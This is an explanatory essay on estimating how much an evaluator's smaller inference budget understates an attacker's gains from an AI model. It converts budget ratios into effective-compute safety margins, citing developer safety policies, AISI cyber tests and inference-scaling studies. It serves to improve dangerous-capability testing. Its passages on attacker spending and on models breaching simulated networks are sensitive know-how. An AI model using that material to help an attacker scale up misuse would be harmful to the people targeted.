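# Converting an Evaluator's Inference-Budget Shortfall into an Effective-Compute Margin, with Uncertainty

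## The evaluator's smaller budget and the three-step correction

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators run them too. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, often with tools such as a command line or a web browser, and counts how many it completes. The result informs decisions about whether to release the model and how strong its safeguards need to be.

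A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and every token takes computation, which costs money. Testers therefore always cap the computation a model can use on a task, and this cap is called the inference budget. An attacker with access to the same model has no reason to keep to it, and may care enough about one task to use twenty or a thousand times more. The evaluator's score can then understate what the attacker would get from the model.

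With this correction, the evaluator estimates the size of that gap by converting the shortfall in inference budget into an equivalent increase in training compute, then looking up how well a model trained with that much more compute would do.

### Compute, thresholds and margins

Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to make a model, and inference compute is the computation anyone uses afterwards to run it on a task. Both can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The totals are so large that people in the field talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, the EU's AI Act sets one of its regulatory thresholds at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A 20-fold difference is about 1.3 orders of magnitude, because log₁₀ 20 ≈ 1.3.

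Raw training compute is a poor guide to capability over time because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. Effective compute adjusts for this. Anthropic's risk framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that a K-fold increase in the baseline model's training compute would have brought. Because this definition measures performance in units of training compute, a score gain from running a model for longer can also be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute, and the correction relies on this conversion.

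A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined these attackers as having funding and up to a year to devote to the project. A test run that ends after a few million tokens covers very little of that work.

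A safety margin, or safety buffer, is a gap that a developer deliberately leaves between a model's measured capability and the threshold. It allows for what the test missed and what may change afterwards. A margin of eight in effective compute means that the model could have been trained with eight times as much effective compute and still have stayed under the threshold.

### When a low score means a short run

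Budget limits scores in some cases but not all. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, by applying lower spending caps to completed runs, so that the model, tasks and transcripts stay the same at every budget. Success on Cybench rose with both dollars and tokens, but the size of the rise varied a great deal between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points from budget beyond $0.80 per attempt, because it finished most of the challenges it could solve for less than that. On BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the top score at comparatively low cost, and agents that spent more did not reliably do better.

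Even when a model regularly hits its token limit, a larger budget may not help it much. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymised model regularly ran into its limit. The testers simulated limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens, counting a task as solved only if the original run had solved it within the simulated limit. Substantially larger budgets barely raised that model's success rate on Cybench. The testers thought it may have been spending its tokens without making progress.

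Both analyses simulate budgets only up to the original cap. A run that failed at the cap counts as a failure at every smaller budget, and the analyses can't show what it would have done with ten times the budget. A flat curve up to the cap is a reason to expect little improvement above it, but measuring that improvement takes longer runs, like those in the budget sweeps by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. A low score could therefore reflect either a weak model or a short run, so the correction needs a term for how far increasing the budget keeps helping.

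### Buffers and triggers in developers' policies

Safety margins have been stated in units of compute since at least September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic was concerned that a model could pass a dangerous level between tests, because thorough tests take time and models keep growing while the testers work. It committed to testing after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and every three months regardless, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also aimed to design the tests to trigger 6-fold short of the level that concerned it. This buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue during the evaluations. The policy loosely defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train the model without any improvements in technique, and proposed to track it through measures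 such as the model's prediction error on a test set.

The buffer left little room for an attacker with a larger inference budget than the evaluator's, according to a rough calculation that Anthropic did not make. Suppose a model just misses the trigger at one test and then grows 4-fold before the next. A factor of 1.5 remains of the 6-fold buffer. If ten times more inference is equivalent to about five times more training, as in the example below, that factor covers an attacker who uses less than twice the evaluator's inference budget. The entire 6-fold buffer, with no growth between tests, covers a budget ratio of about 13. Anthropic nevertheless expected the buffer to help with under-tested models as well. If a deployed model turned out to be able to pass the dangerous-capability tests after all, the company thought the buffer would make it unnecessary to withdraw the model in most cases.

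Three months later, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, quantified part of what tests can miss. They surveyed improvements that people make to a model after its initial training, such as tool use, better prompting, and generating many answers and choosing the best. For each, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. Most gains were above 5 and some were above 20. They concluded that evaluators should treat any measurement of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound, and suggested a safety buffer, citing Anthropic's.

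Their buffer, however, consisted of easier pass marks, such as a lower success rate for counting a task as passed, rather than a margin of compute. Anthropic had done something similar. By Davidson and colleagues' account, the company counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and the evaluation as triggered if the model passed half the tasks. Nobody had shown that those pass marks sat 6-fold below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues thus had both parts of a compute-sized correction but did not combine them, although they did remark that tracking compute-equivalent gains over time would help in designing buffers.

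Anthropic kept the 6-fold buffer for about a year. Its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of how the first version had worked. The tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, because staff could not confidently predict its size with current techniques. They had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also lacked best-of-N sampling (taking many answers and keeping the best) or chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step), both of which use more inference compute. Anthropic judged the risk of serious underestimation to be low, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In Version 2.0, issued the same day, it dropped the 6-fold buffer because it considered the science of evaluations not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It kept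 the 4-fold trigger and extended the three-month interval to six months.

By version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic's policy mentioned the attacker's resources. It required testers to show that, "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", they could not draw sufficiently useful results out of the model. This requirement comes close to stating the problem treated here, but the policy gave no formula for the extrapolation. It also set two separate thresholds for when a full assessment was due. One was a 4-fold increase in effective compute, and the other was six months' worth of better fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods. The second was measured in months because Anthropic did "not yet have a metric" that could estimate those improvements more precisely. Extra inference spending also makes a trained model perform better, but the 2025 definition of effective compute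 did not account for it, only for FLOP and better algorithms in a pretrained model.

The 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* have no compute trigger. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February, introduced Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describing the company's models' capabilities, the safeguards in place and its view of the overall risk. It also required the company to publish analyses of certain new models between reports. Version 3.4, from July, keeps the schedule and the interim analyses, though it rewords the requirement for the analyses. An analysis is due when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all those whose main risks it has already analysed in public. One is also due within 30 days after Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage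 or automated research than those it has analysed. The policy does not define "significantly" as a multiple of effective compute in either case.

A fixed multiple could trigger for no good reason, or fail to trigger when a new technique that takes little compute makes an old model dangerous, so there is some case for using judgement instead. However, judgement gives outsiders less to check. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed the Risk Reports but pointed out that the new arrangements still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

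*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer, besides Anthropic, that may test more often or adjust its tests' alert levels if progress suggests that "our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The quoted passages don't give the buffer's size, and the reviewers asked for more detail on how the developer ensures it is wide enough. They added that this matters more for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because more inference compute can often raise their capabilities.

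### The three steps

To make the correction, first divide the attacker's inference budget by the evaluator's, in the same unit and for the same task. This is the budget ratio R, and its logarithm is r = log10 R. Next convert it into an effective-compute margin,

m = γ × min(r, s),

where the exchange rate γ is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that match one order of magnitude of extra inference compute, and the usable span s is the number of orders of magnitude of extra inference over which performance still rises. Finally, take a curve of capability against effective compute, move along it from the tested model by a factor of 10^m, and compare the capability found there with the threshold.

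If the shortfall is 20-fold, γ = 0.7, and the model can use all of the extra budget, then m = 0.7 × 1.3 ≈ 0.91, which is a margin of about 8 times.

An eightfold margin is larger than the entire 2023 buffer. Anthropic's 2025 policy estimates, partly informally, that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, an eightfold gain takes about seven months. On these numbers, an evaluator with a twentieth of the attacker's budget would be testing something like the model of seven months earlier.

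The value of 0.7 comes from a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which adds 0.7 of an order of magnitude of effective compute for every order of magnitude of inference. The essay is about regulation, where a model trained below a legal compute limit might, with enough inference, perform like one trained above it. It also cautions that the benefit of extra inference depends heavily on the task and that many techniques reach a plateau. The cap s accounts for that plateau. Without it, the correction would give an attacker with a million times the evaluator's budget a margin of more than 10,000, however little of that budget the model could use. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) makes the same kind of conversion for the same legal purpose, citing estimates that two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference can save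 about two orders of magnitude of training.

Published work therefore supplies the parts of the three-step correction: a unit, a conversion rate, the notion of a buffer, and a requirement to extrapolate to realistic attackers. Searches found no published assessment that carries out the whole correction, from an estimated budget ratio to a compute margin to a projected capability. One may still exist, and developers may do something similar privately. Until one is found, the correction is best regarded as a combination of tested and partly tested parts, with no record yet of how well they work together.

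## Estimating how much more an attacker can spend

The budget ratio R is the attacker's inference budget for a task divided by the evaluator's. It is only meaningful if both budgets are for the same model and in the same unit. If the attacker's budget is 100 times the evaluator's, r = log₁₀ R = 2. The right figure for the evaluator's budget is the cap on a run, because the cap determines which successes the test could have recorded. Average spending is usually lower than the cap because many runs finish early.

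For an attacker whose resources come in dollars, the ratio is

R = (M × f) / (n × C),

where M is the money available for the whole operation, f is the share of it that goes on inference, n is the number of tasks that have to share it, and C is what the evaluator's cap would cost at the prices the attacker pays. Evaluators know their own cap and can look up prices, so C is the easy part. M, f and n are guesses about people the evaluator has never met.

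R depends on how many targets the attacker's budget has to cover. If an attacker spends $1,000 of inference on one target and the evaluator's run cost $10, R is 100. If the same $1,000 has to cover a campaign against 100 companies, the attacker can spend only $10 on each, and R is 1. C depends on how the evaluator scores repeated runs. Ten $10 runs cost $100 in total, but if the evaluator reports the average success rate of a single run, C is still $10. C is $100 only if a task counts as solved when any of the ten runs solves it.

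### Tokens, dollars, turns and hours

Tokens and dollars give nearly the same ratio if both sides use the same model at the same prices. Prices differ greatly between models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models on a simulated corporate network with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

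Suppose an evaluator tested DeepSeek V4-Pro at 100 million tokens and wants to estimate R for an attacker with $1,000. At DeepSeek's price, $1,000 buys about 840 such runs, so r = 2.9. Converting the $1,000 into tokens at the Opus price instead gives about 12 runs and r = 1.1. At an exchange rate of 0.7, this mistake makes the effective-compute margin about 20 times too small, provided the model could have used the extra budget.

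Lower token prices don't always make completed tasks cheaper, either. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling while tokens kept getting cheaper, because reasoning models used more of them. Similarly, in AISI's figures, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 for the same number of tokens, but only about 45 times cheaper per task on tasks that both models always solved. R doesn't account for switching to a cheaper model, because it compares two budgets for one model, so the cheaper model needs its own evaluation.

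Even for one model, the same dollar amount can buy different amounts of inference. Providers charge different rates for the text a model reads and the text it writes; in a sample record from Zhu, output costs four times as much as input. Some agents also use paid tools. *Beyond Success Rate* included web-search and domain-lookup fees, as well as tokens, in the spending cap for its defensive benchmark. An evaluator who includes such fees in C has to include them in the attacker's budget too.

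Limits in turns are harder to compare because a turn, one round in which the model acts and reads the result, can be short or very long. In joint work with AISI published in March 2026, Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, allowed 1,000 turns per run. Under that cap, Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

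*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) converts turn limits into tokens for SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark. It counts the tokens each of its own transcripts had used by the turn at which the published limit would have stopped it, averages the counts within each model, and takes the median across models. A 50-turn limit converts to 473,000 tokens and a 250-turn limit to 16 million. The higher limit allows five times as many turns but about 34 times as many tokens, probably because an agent rereads its growing transcript at every turn. An evaluator who compared the two limits in turns would estimate r at 0.7, whereas comparing them in tokens gives 1.5.

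Elapsed hours are a poor unit of spending because anyone can run several copies of a model at once. AISI's tests on Zero Energy, the hardest of the simulated networks in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), are an example. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The model broke into the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. Twelve runs of that length don't fit end to end into four days, so AISI must have run some at the same time.

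FLOP would be the best unit for the next step of the correction, which trades inference compute against training compute. Developers of closed models seldom publish enough detail to calculate the ratio in FLOP exactly, but for a single model it is close to the ratio in tokens. Hours of chip time are close to FLOP but can include training. For example, *The “Bubble” of Risk* (Wei) describes an attacker with eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of under $36, who can use some of that time to fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts. R should exclude spending on fine-tuning.

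In most cases the evaluator should measure spending in tokens, converting the attacker's dollars at the tested model's price. The evaluator should also date the estimate, because prices fall quickly. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

### One long run or many short ones

An attacker with R = 100 could use a hundred times the evaluator's tokens on one run, or do a hundred runs of the original length. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by dividing a fixed token budget among ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the average solve rate rose from 42% for one long run to 61% for ten short ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose from 63% to 65%, and three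 of the newer models did worse with the budget split.

Splitting the token budget across several runs helped only once each run had enough tokens to make progress on the task. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An evaluator who reports R should therefore say how they assume the attacker divides tokens among runs.

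Scores for split budgets also assume that identifying a successful run is free. For example, suppose a model solves a task in 2% of runs at $10 each, and an attacker has $1,000. If the attacker can see at once whether a run has worked, 100 tries give an 87% chance of at least one success. If each result costs $90 to check, the money covers only ten tries and the chance falls to 18%. An attacker who can't check results at all has to pick one of the 100 answers at random, which gives a 2% chance of success, the same as a single run.

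Parallel attempts therefore count fully towards R only if the attacker can cheaply tell which ones succeeded. If checking costs money, that money is part of the cost of each attempt, which in this example lowers R from 100 to 10. The 87% is also optimistic because it assumes the runs are independent. If the task depends on something the model doesn't know, all hundred may fail.

Hacking attempts are usually easy to check. Wei points out that an attacker has either breached the system or not, and this clear signal makes it easy to retry and refine. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where something outside the model can verify an answer, for example by running code, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. A novice following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might need weeks in a laboratory to learn whether the instructions were right.

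Some cases fall in between. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model could choose among several submissions well enough to recover much of the lost performance on some benchmarks. Feedback also makes a single long run more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model resubmit answers added 25 percentage points when it learned whether each one was right, and 9 when it didn't.

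Wei lists repeated sampling among an attacker's strategies for environments where actions leave no permanent trace. On a live network, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the defenders, which can limit retries before the attacker runs out of tokens. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody monitoring and responding. Its results therefore can't show how many retries an attacker would get against a real victim.

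Where retries are possible, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the spending cap on each run is so low that runs stop too soon, and it rises again at very high caps because the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who can recognise success would do best to stop each unsuccessful run near the cap with the lowest cost per success and start again. Dividing the attacker's inference budget by that lowest cost gives a rough estimate of how many successes to expect, but only for tasks the evaluator has seen the model solve at least once.

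### What evaluators spend

In the March 2026 work, AISI capped its runs at 50 million tokens. They cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The definition of R calls for what the most expensive models would cost if they used up the cap, and $60 is closer to that than $10 is. Using the $10 average is convenient in examples but could overstate R by a factor of up to six. Many other testers allow far fewer tokens. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the field's typical token budgets.

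Runs on Zero Energy took longer and cost more. Constantin gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took a median of 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. These are the costs of successful runs, so the caps must have been at least as high. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. An evaluator would want to know R for a failure like this.

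Outsiders often can't work out C. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report benchmark results and found no token budget in 69% of them, no time limit in 77% and no cost cap in 93%.

Testing is expensive mainly because of the number of runs. An attacker may need only one success against one target, while a tester has to run a whole suite of tasks several times. AISI's comparison of open-weight models used 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each, which makes 350 runs. A suite of that size costs $3,500 at $10 a run, up to $350,000 with a limit of $1,000 a run, and up to $35 million with a limit of $100,000 a run. Even an attacker with only the evaluator's $3,500 reaches R = 350 by spending it all on one task.

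More money would not remove every limit on testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that researchers often share a single connection to it with a usage limit. In four days, a tester could complete two GPT-6 Astra runs of median length one after the other, and the shared limit makes it hard to run many at once. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, and that testers "have to stay on their good side."

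### Attackers and their money

An attacker who can spend $1,000 on inference for one task has R = 100 relative to AISI's average run, and one who can spend $100,000 has R = 10,000. Both ratios are smaller if the denominator is the cost of a capped run instead.

| Attacker's inference spending on one task | Against $10 (average run) | Against $60 (upper limit for a capped run) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | R = 100, r = 2.0 | R ≈ 17, r ≈ 1.2 |
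| $100,000 | R = 10,000, r = 4.0 | R ≈ 1,700, r ≈ 3.2 |

Both attackers' budgets exceed those in published tests. At the Opus price, $1,000 buys about 1.2 billion tokens and $100,000 about 120 billion. The largest caps in McFadyen and colleagues' data were 50 million tokens for short hacking challenges and 100 million for The Last Ones, the simulated network in AISI's open-weight comparison. The $1,000 budget is 1.1 orders of magnitude above the larger cap, and the $100,000 budget is 3.1 orders above it. The Zero Energy runs extend the tested range somewhat, but even GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 is less than half the smaller budget. Whether a model could do anything useful with so many more tokens depends on its usable span.

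*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND on protecting a model's trained parameters from theft, sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity. Irregular's summary, which has the same title, describes the classes as ranging from opportunistic criminals who want money to highly resourced nation-state operations. An operation in the top class has the equivalent of up to 1,000 highly skilled people, years of time and as much as $1 billion. RAND used five such classes again in a later report on protecting the know-how behind AI models.

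These classes describe attempts to steal a model, and the budget must cover everything the operation needs. The $1 billion is therefore a value for M in the formula, but it is far too high as an estimate of spending on inference.

The attacker in Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, falls between these extremes. The policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. The threshold for known weapons still concerns people with only a basic technical background.

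How much of the money goes to inference depends on what else the attack requires. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that information about a single zero-day, a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Buying one would take at least half of a $100,000 budget. A weapons programme has to pay for laboratories, materials and staff. But both Astra models found their own way into Zero Energy, where AISI had planted no route. An attacker with a model like that might spend money on inference instead of buying a zero-day, which would raise f.

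Some attackers won't be able to spend their whole inference budget, because a company that hosts its own model can monitor and ban users. As AISI notes in its open-weight comparison, developers can't apply such measures to every copy of a model once its weights are public.

### A distribution for r

Since M, f and n are all uncertain, a single value of r would look more precise than it is. In logarithms the formula becomes a sum:

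r = log₁₀ M + log₁₀ f − log₁₀ n − log₁₀ C.

If M and f are both lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, then r is normally distributed too. Its mean is the sum of the means of those logarithms, and its variance is the sum of their variances if the errors are independent.

Suppose an evaluator's median estimates are that a small criminal group with one target has $100,000 and spends 10% of it on inference. Against a cap worth $60, the median is r = 5 − 1 − 1.8 = 2.2, so R is about 170. If the evaluator's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude for the money and 0.4 for the share, the standard deviation of r is √(0.5² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.64. The middle 90% then runs from r = 1.2 to 3.3, or from about 15 to 1,900 times the evaluator's budget. A share can't be more than 100%, so the evaluator should discard draws above that (about 0.6% here).

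If there are several classes of attacker, the evaluator can build a distribution for each and combine them in a weighted mixture. Sampling from the mixture involves picking a class at random according to the weights, drawing M and f for that class, calculating r, and repeating these steps many thousands of times. The next table illustrates this with invented budgets, shares and weights. Each attacker has one target, and the evaluator's cap is again worth $60.

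| Class | Median money | Median inference share | Median r | Weight by number of attackers | Weight by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1,000 | 50% | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| Small group | $100,000 | 10% | 2.2 | 9% | 30% |
| Well-resourced team | $3 million | 10% | 3.7 | 1% | 20% |

With a standard deviation of 0.64 in every class, weighting by the number of attackers gives a median R of about 10 and a 95th percentile of 280. Weighting by expected harm gives a median of about 50 and a 95th percentile of about 14,000. The budgets are the same in both calculations, so the choice of weights alone changes the 95th percentile about 50-fold, more than a sixfold error in C would. The weights are also the input with the least data behind them, so it makes sense to publish r for each class as well as for the mixture. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own.

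### The richest attacker or the most numerous

When a single successful attack would be a catastrophe, there is a good argument for basing the estimate on the richest plausible attacker's budget, since other attackers' smaller budgets do little to reduce the risk. For AI that could automate research in fields such as weapons development, Anthropic likewise recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Brown, in a talk called *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes more generally that developers' preparedness frameworks should account for realistic high-compute use.

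However, the richest attackers have values of r outside the range of any existing data. An operation with $1 billion that spends a tenth of it on inference for one task outspends a $60 cap by a factor R of about 1.7 million, so r = 6.2. Such an attacker may also need the model least, because an organisation with 1,000 experts can already do much of what the evaluation tests for. A high projected score would therefore be weak evidence of how much harm the model adds.

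Far more people have $1,000, and skill may be what they lack. That would cover about six GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy at the median cost, though AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and a setup error gave it a head start. Wei and colleagues at Princeton needed less than $36 of chip time to raise an agent's success rate on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% over the baseline. For attackers like these, r is about 1 or 2, where projections have the most evidence behind them. But an evaluator who considers only these attackers will miss any capability that appears only with a large budget.

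The threshold being tested often determines which attacker budget to assume. A test against Anthropic's threshold for known weapons should use the budget of an individual or a small team, and a test against its threshold for novel weapons should assume millions of dollars. If a threshold doesn't specify an attacker, a mixture of attackers weighted by expected harm is easier to defend than either extreme. The choice of attacker matters less when the usable span of extra inference is short. If performance stops rising after 1.5 orders of magnitude of extra inference, the small group and the well-resourced team in the table get the same margin at their median budgets, even though the well-resourced team has 30 times as much money.

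## The exchange rate between inference and training compute

An evaluator converts the budget ratio into training compute with the exchange rate γ, the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that match one order of magnitude of extra inference compute. Most published estimates of γ are between 0.5 and 1, but they come from board games, programming problems and science questions rather than dangerous-capability tests, and they don't all measure inference in the same unit.

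### Deriving γ from equal performance

Suppose that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the two kinds of compute like this:

log-odds of success = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × log₁₀(inference compute) + constant.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The capability slope a is the gain in log-odds from ten times more training compute. The inference slope b is the gain from ten times more inference compute. To gain b from training instead, a developer would have to increase training compute by b/a orders of magnitude, so

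γ = b/a.

The same result comes from a curve joining all combinations of training and inference compute that give the same success rate. On logarithmic axes, the formula makes this curve a straight line, and each order of magnitude of inference compute added along it replaces b/a orders of magnitude of training compute.

For example, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.7, and a model solves 20% of its tasks, a log-odds of −1.39. Ten times more inference compute raises the log-odds by 0.7 to −0.69, a success rate of about a third. Five times more training compute would do the same, because log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7.

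Real curves trading inference against training compute bend, and Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, describes them as L-shaped. Extra inference eventually stops helping along one arm, as does extra training along the other. γ is therefore a local slope, valid near the tested model's position on the curve, and the usable span s has to account for the point beyond which one can no longer substitute for the other.

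The exchange rate at a single point is the same whether performance is measured in log-odds or percentage points, because changing the scale multiplies a and b by the same factor. Over larger steps the choice of scale matters, because the percentage scale compresses differences near 0 and 100.

### Figures that run in both directions

Some researchers report how much inference a given amount of training replaces, and others report the reverse. If ten times more training replaces N times more inference, then γ = 1/log₁₀ N. If saving one order of magnitude of training takes X orders of magnitude of inference, then γ = 1/X. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* expresses the tradeoff as β orders of magnitude of training for α orders of magnitude of inference, so γ = β/α.

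Inverting the exchange rate by mistake can greatly change the answer. If 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to one of training compute, γ is 0.67, and a hundredfold gap in inference budget is equivalent to about 22 times more training compute. An evaluator who took γ to be 1.5 would get 1,000 times more.

Epoch AI's essay also allows an indirect check on γ. A developer who wants to reach a given level of performance with the least total compute should use γ units for inference for every unit used for training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or roughly 36 trillion a year. Epoch AI compares this with a training run of about 10 trillion tokens, where each token requires three times as much compute as an inference token. The ratio of inference to training compute is then 36 to 30, which implies a γ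 of 1.2 if OpenAI was minimising total compute. This is weak evidence, because the calculation treats all of OpenAI's models as one and no company can predict demand well enough to achieve that minimum.

### Board games and resampled programs

The cleanest experiment is also the one least like a dangerous-capability test. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and learns by playing against itself. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against one another. Some of the snapshots trained on the 9 × 9 board were tested with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

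For each level of play, Jones then found the combinations of training and search that used the least compute. Increasing training compute tenfold reduced the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15, so γ = 1/log₁₀ 15 ≈ 0.85. The tradeoff was linear in the logarithms, as assumed in the formula above, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and suggested that it didn't because search only has to improve one move, while training has to improve play across all positions.

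This experiment varied both budgets over wide ranges while controlling everything else, which only a large developer can do with a frontier language model. But Hex has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so extra search can always rely on an accurate simulation, while a model planning a laboratory procedure has no such simulator.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023) studied five techniques, some of them for language models, and estimated how far each allows training compute to be traded for inference compute and vice versa. They counted only the range over which the marginal rate was better than 6 to 1. Epoch AI reproduces their table, and dividing the training span by the inference span gives an average γ for each technique except chain-of-thought prompting, for which they gave no figures.

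| Technique | Training span (orders of magnitude) | Inference span (orders of magnitude) | Average γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing parts of a trained network) | about 1 | about 1 | 1.0 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

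An attacker can't use all of these. The developer decides whether to train a smaller model on more data before any attack, and pruning reduces the compute needed for inference rather than turning extra inference into capability. The rows that apply to an attacker are tree search and repeated sampling, with γ between 0.5 and 1. The figure of 0.69 comes from programs in the style of AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate solutions to a programming problem and submits a few of them.

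Tasks with easily verified answers have the lowest γ in the table, even though extra inference helps most on them. The 0.5 is an average over six orders of magnitude, and the marginal rate falls to about one-sixth by the end of that range. An attacker with only ten times the evaluator's budget might start on a steeper part of the curve.

The 0.7 rule in Forethought's essay rests on the same evidence. In the essay, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford cites Jones together with Villalobos and Atkinson for a range of 0.5 to 1, a range based on their work rather than on new measurements. In his later *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord interprets the same two sources as showing that it takes roughly 1,000 times more inference to match 100 times more training, which gives a γ of 0.67. By Jones's own figure, 1,000 times more inference would match about 350 times more training.

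### Which training compute counts

Language models first learn to predict text in pre-training, then practise tasks in reinforcement learning (RL) and learn from whether their answers were right. Ord's later essay compares inference with RL compute alone, which gives a much higher exchange rate.

Ord used OpenAI's published charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. In log-odds, the score rose by 1.39 per order of magnitude of inference compute and 0.69 per order of magnitude of RL compute, so γ measured against RL compute is about 2. Ord also found that o3, which used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, which again makes γ about 2.

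Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that these slopes come from a few points on company charts and that a better RL algorithm can change them greatly. In one study it cites, one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the RL slope would bring Ord's γ down to 1.

Even if Ord's slopes are right, an evaluator can't use a γ of 2 in the correction, because that figure counts only RL compute, which may be a small part of training compute. In Ord's illustration, ten times more RL compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. This increase of 0.04 orders of magnitude brings the same gain as tripling inference compute, so γ against total training compute is only 0.08. If RL compute already equals pre-training compute, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5, and γ is 1.6.

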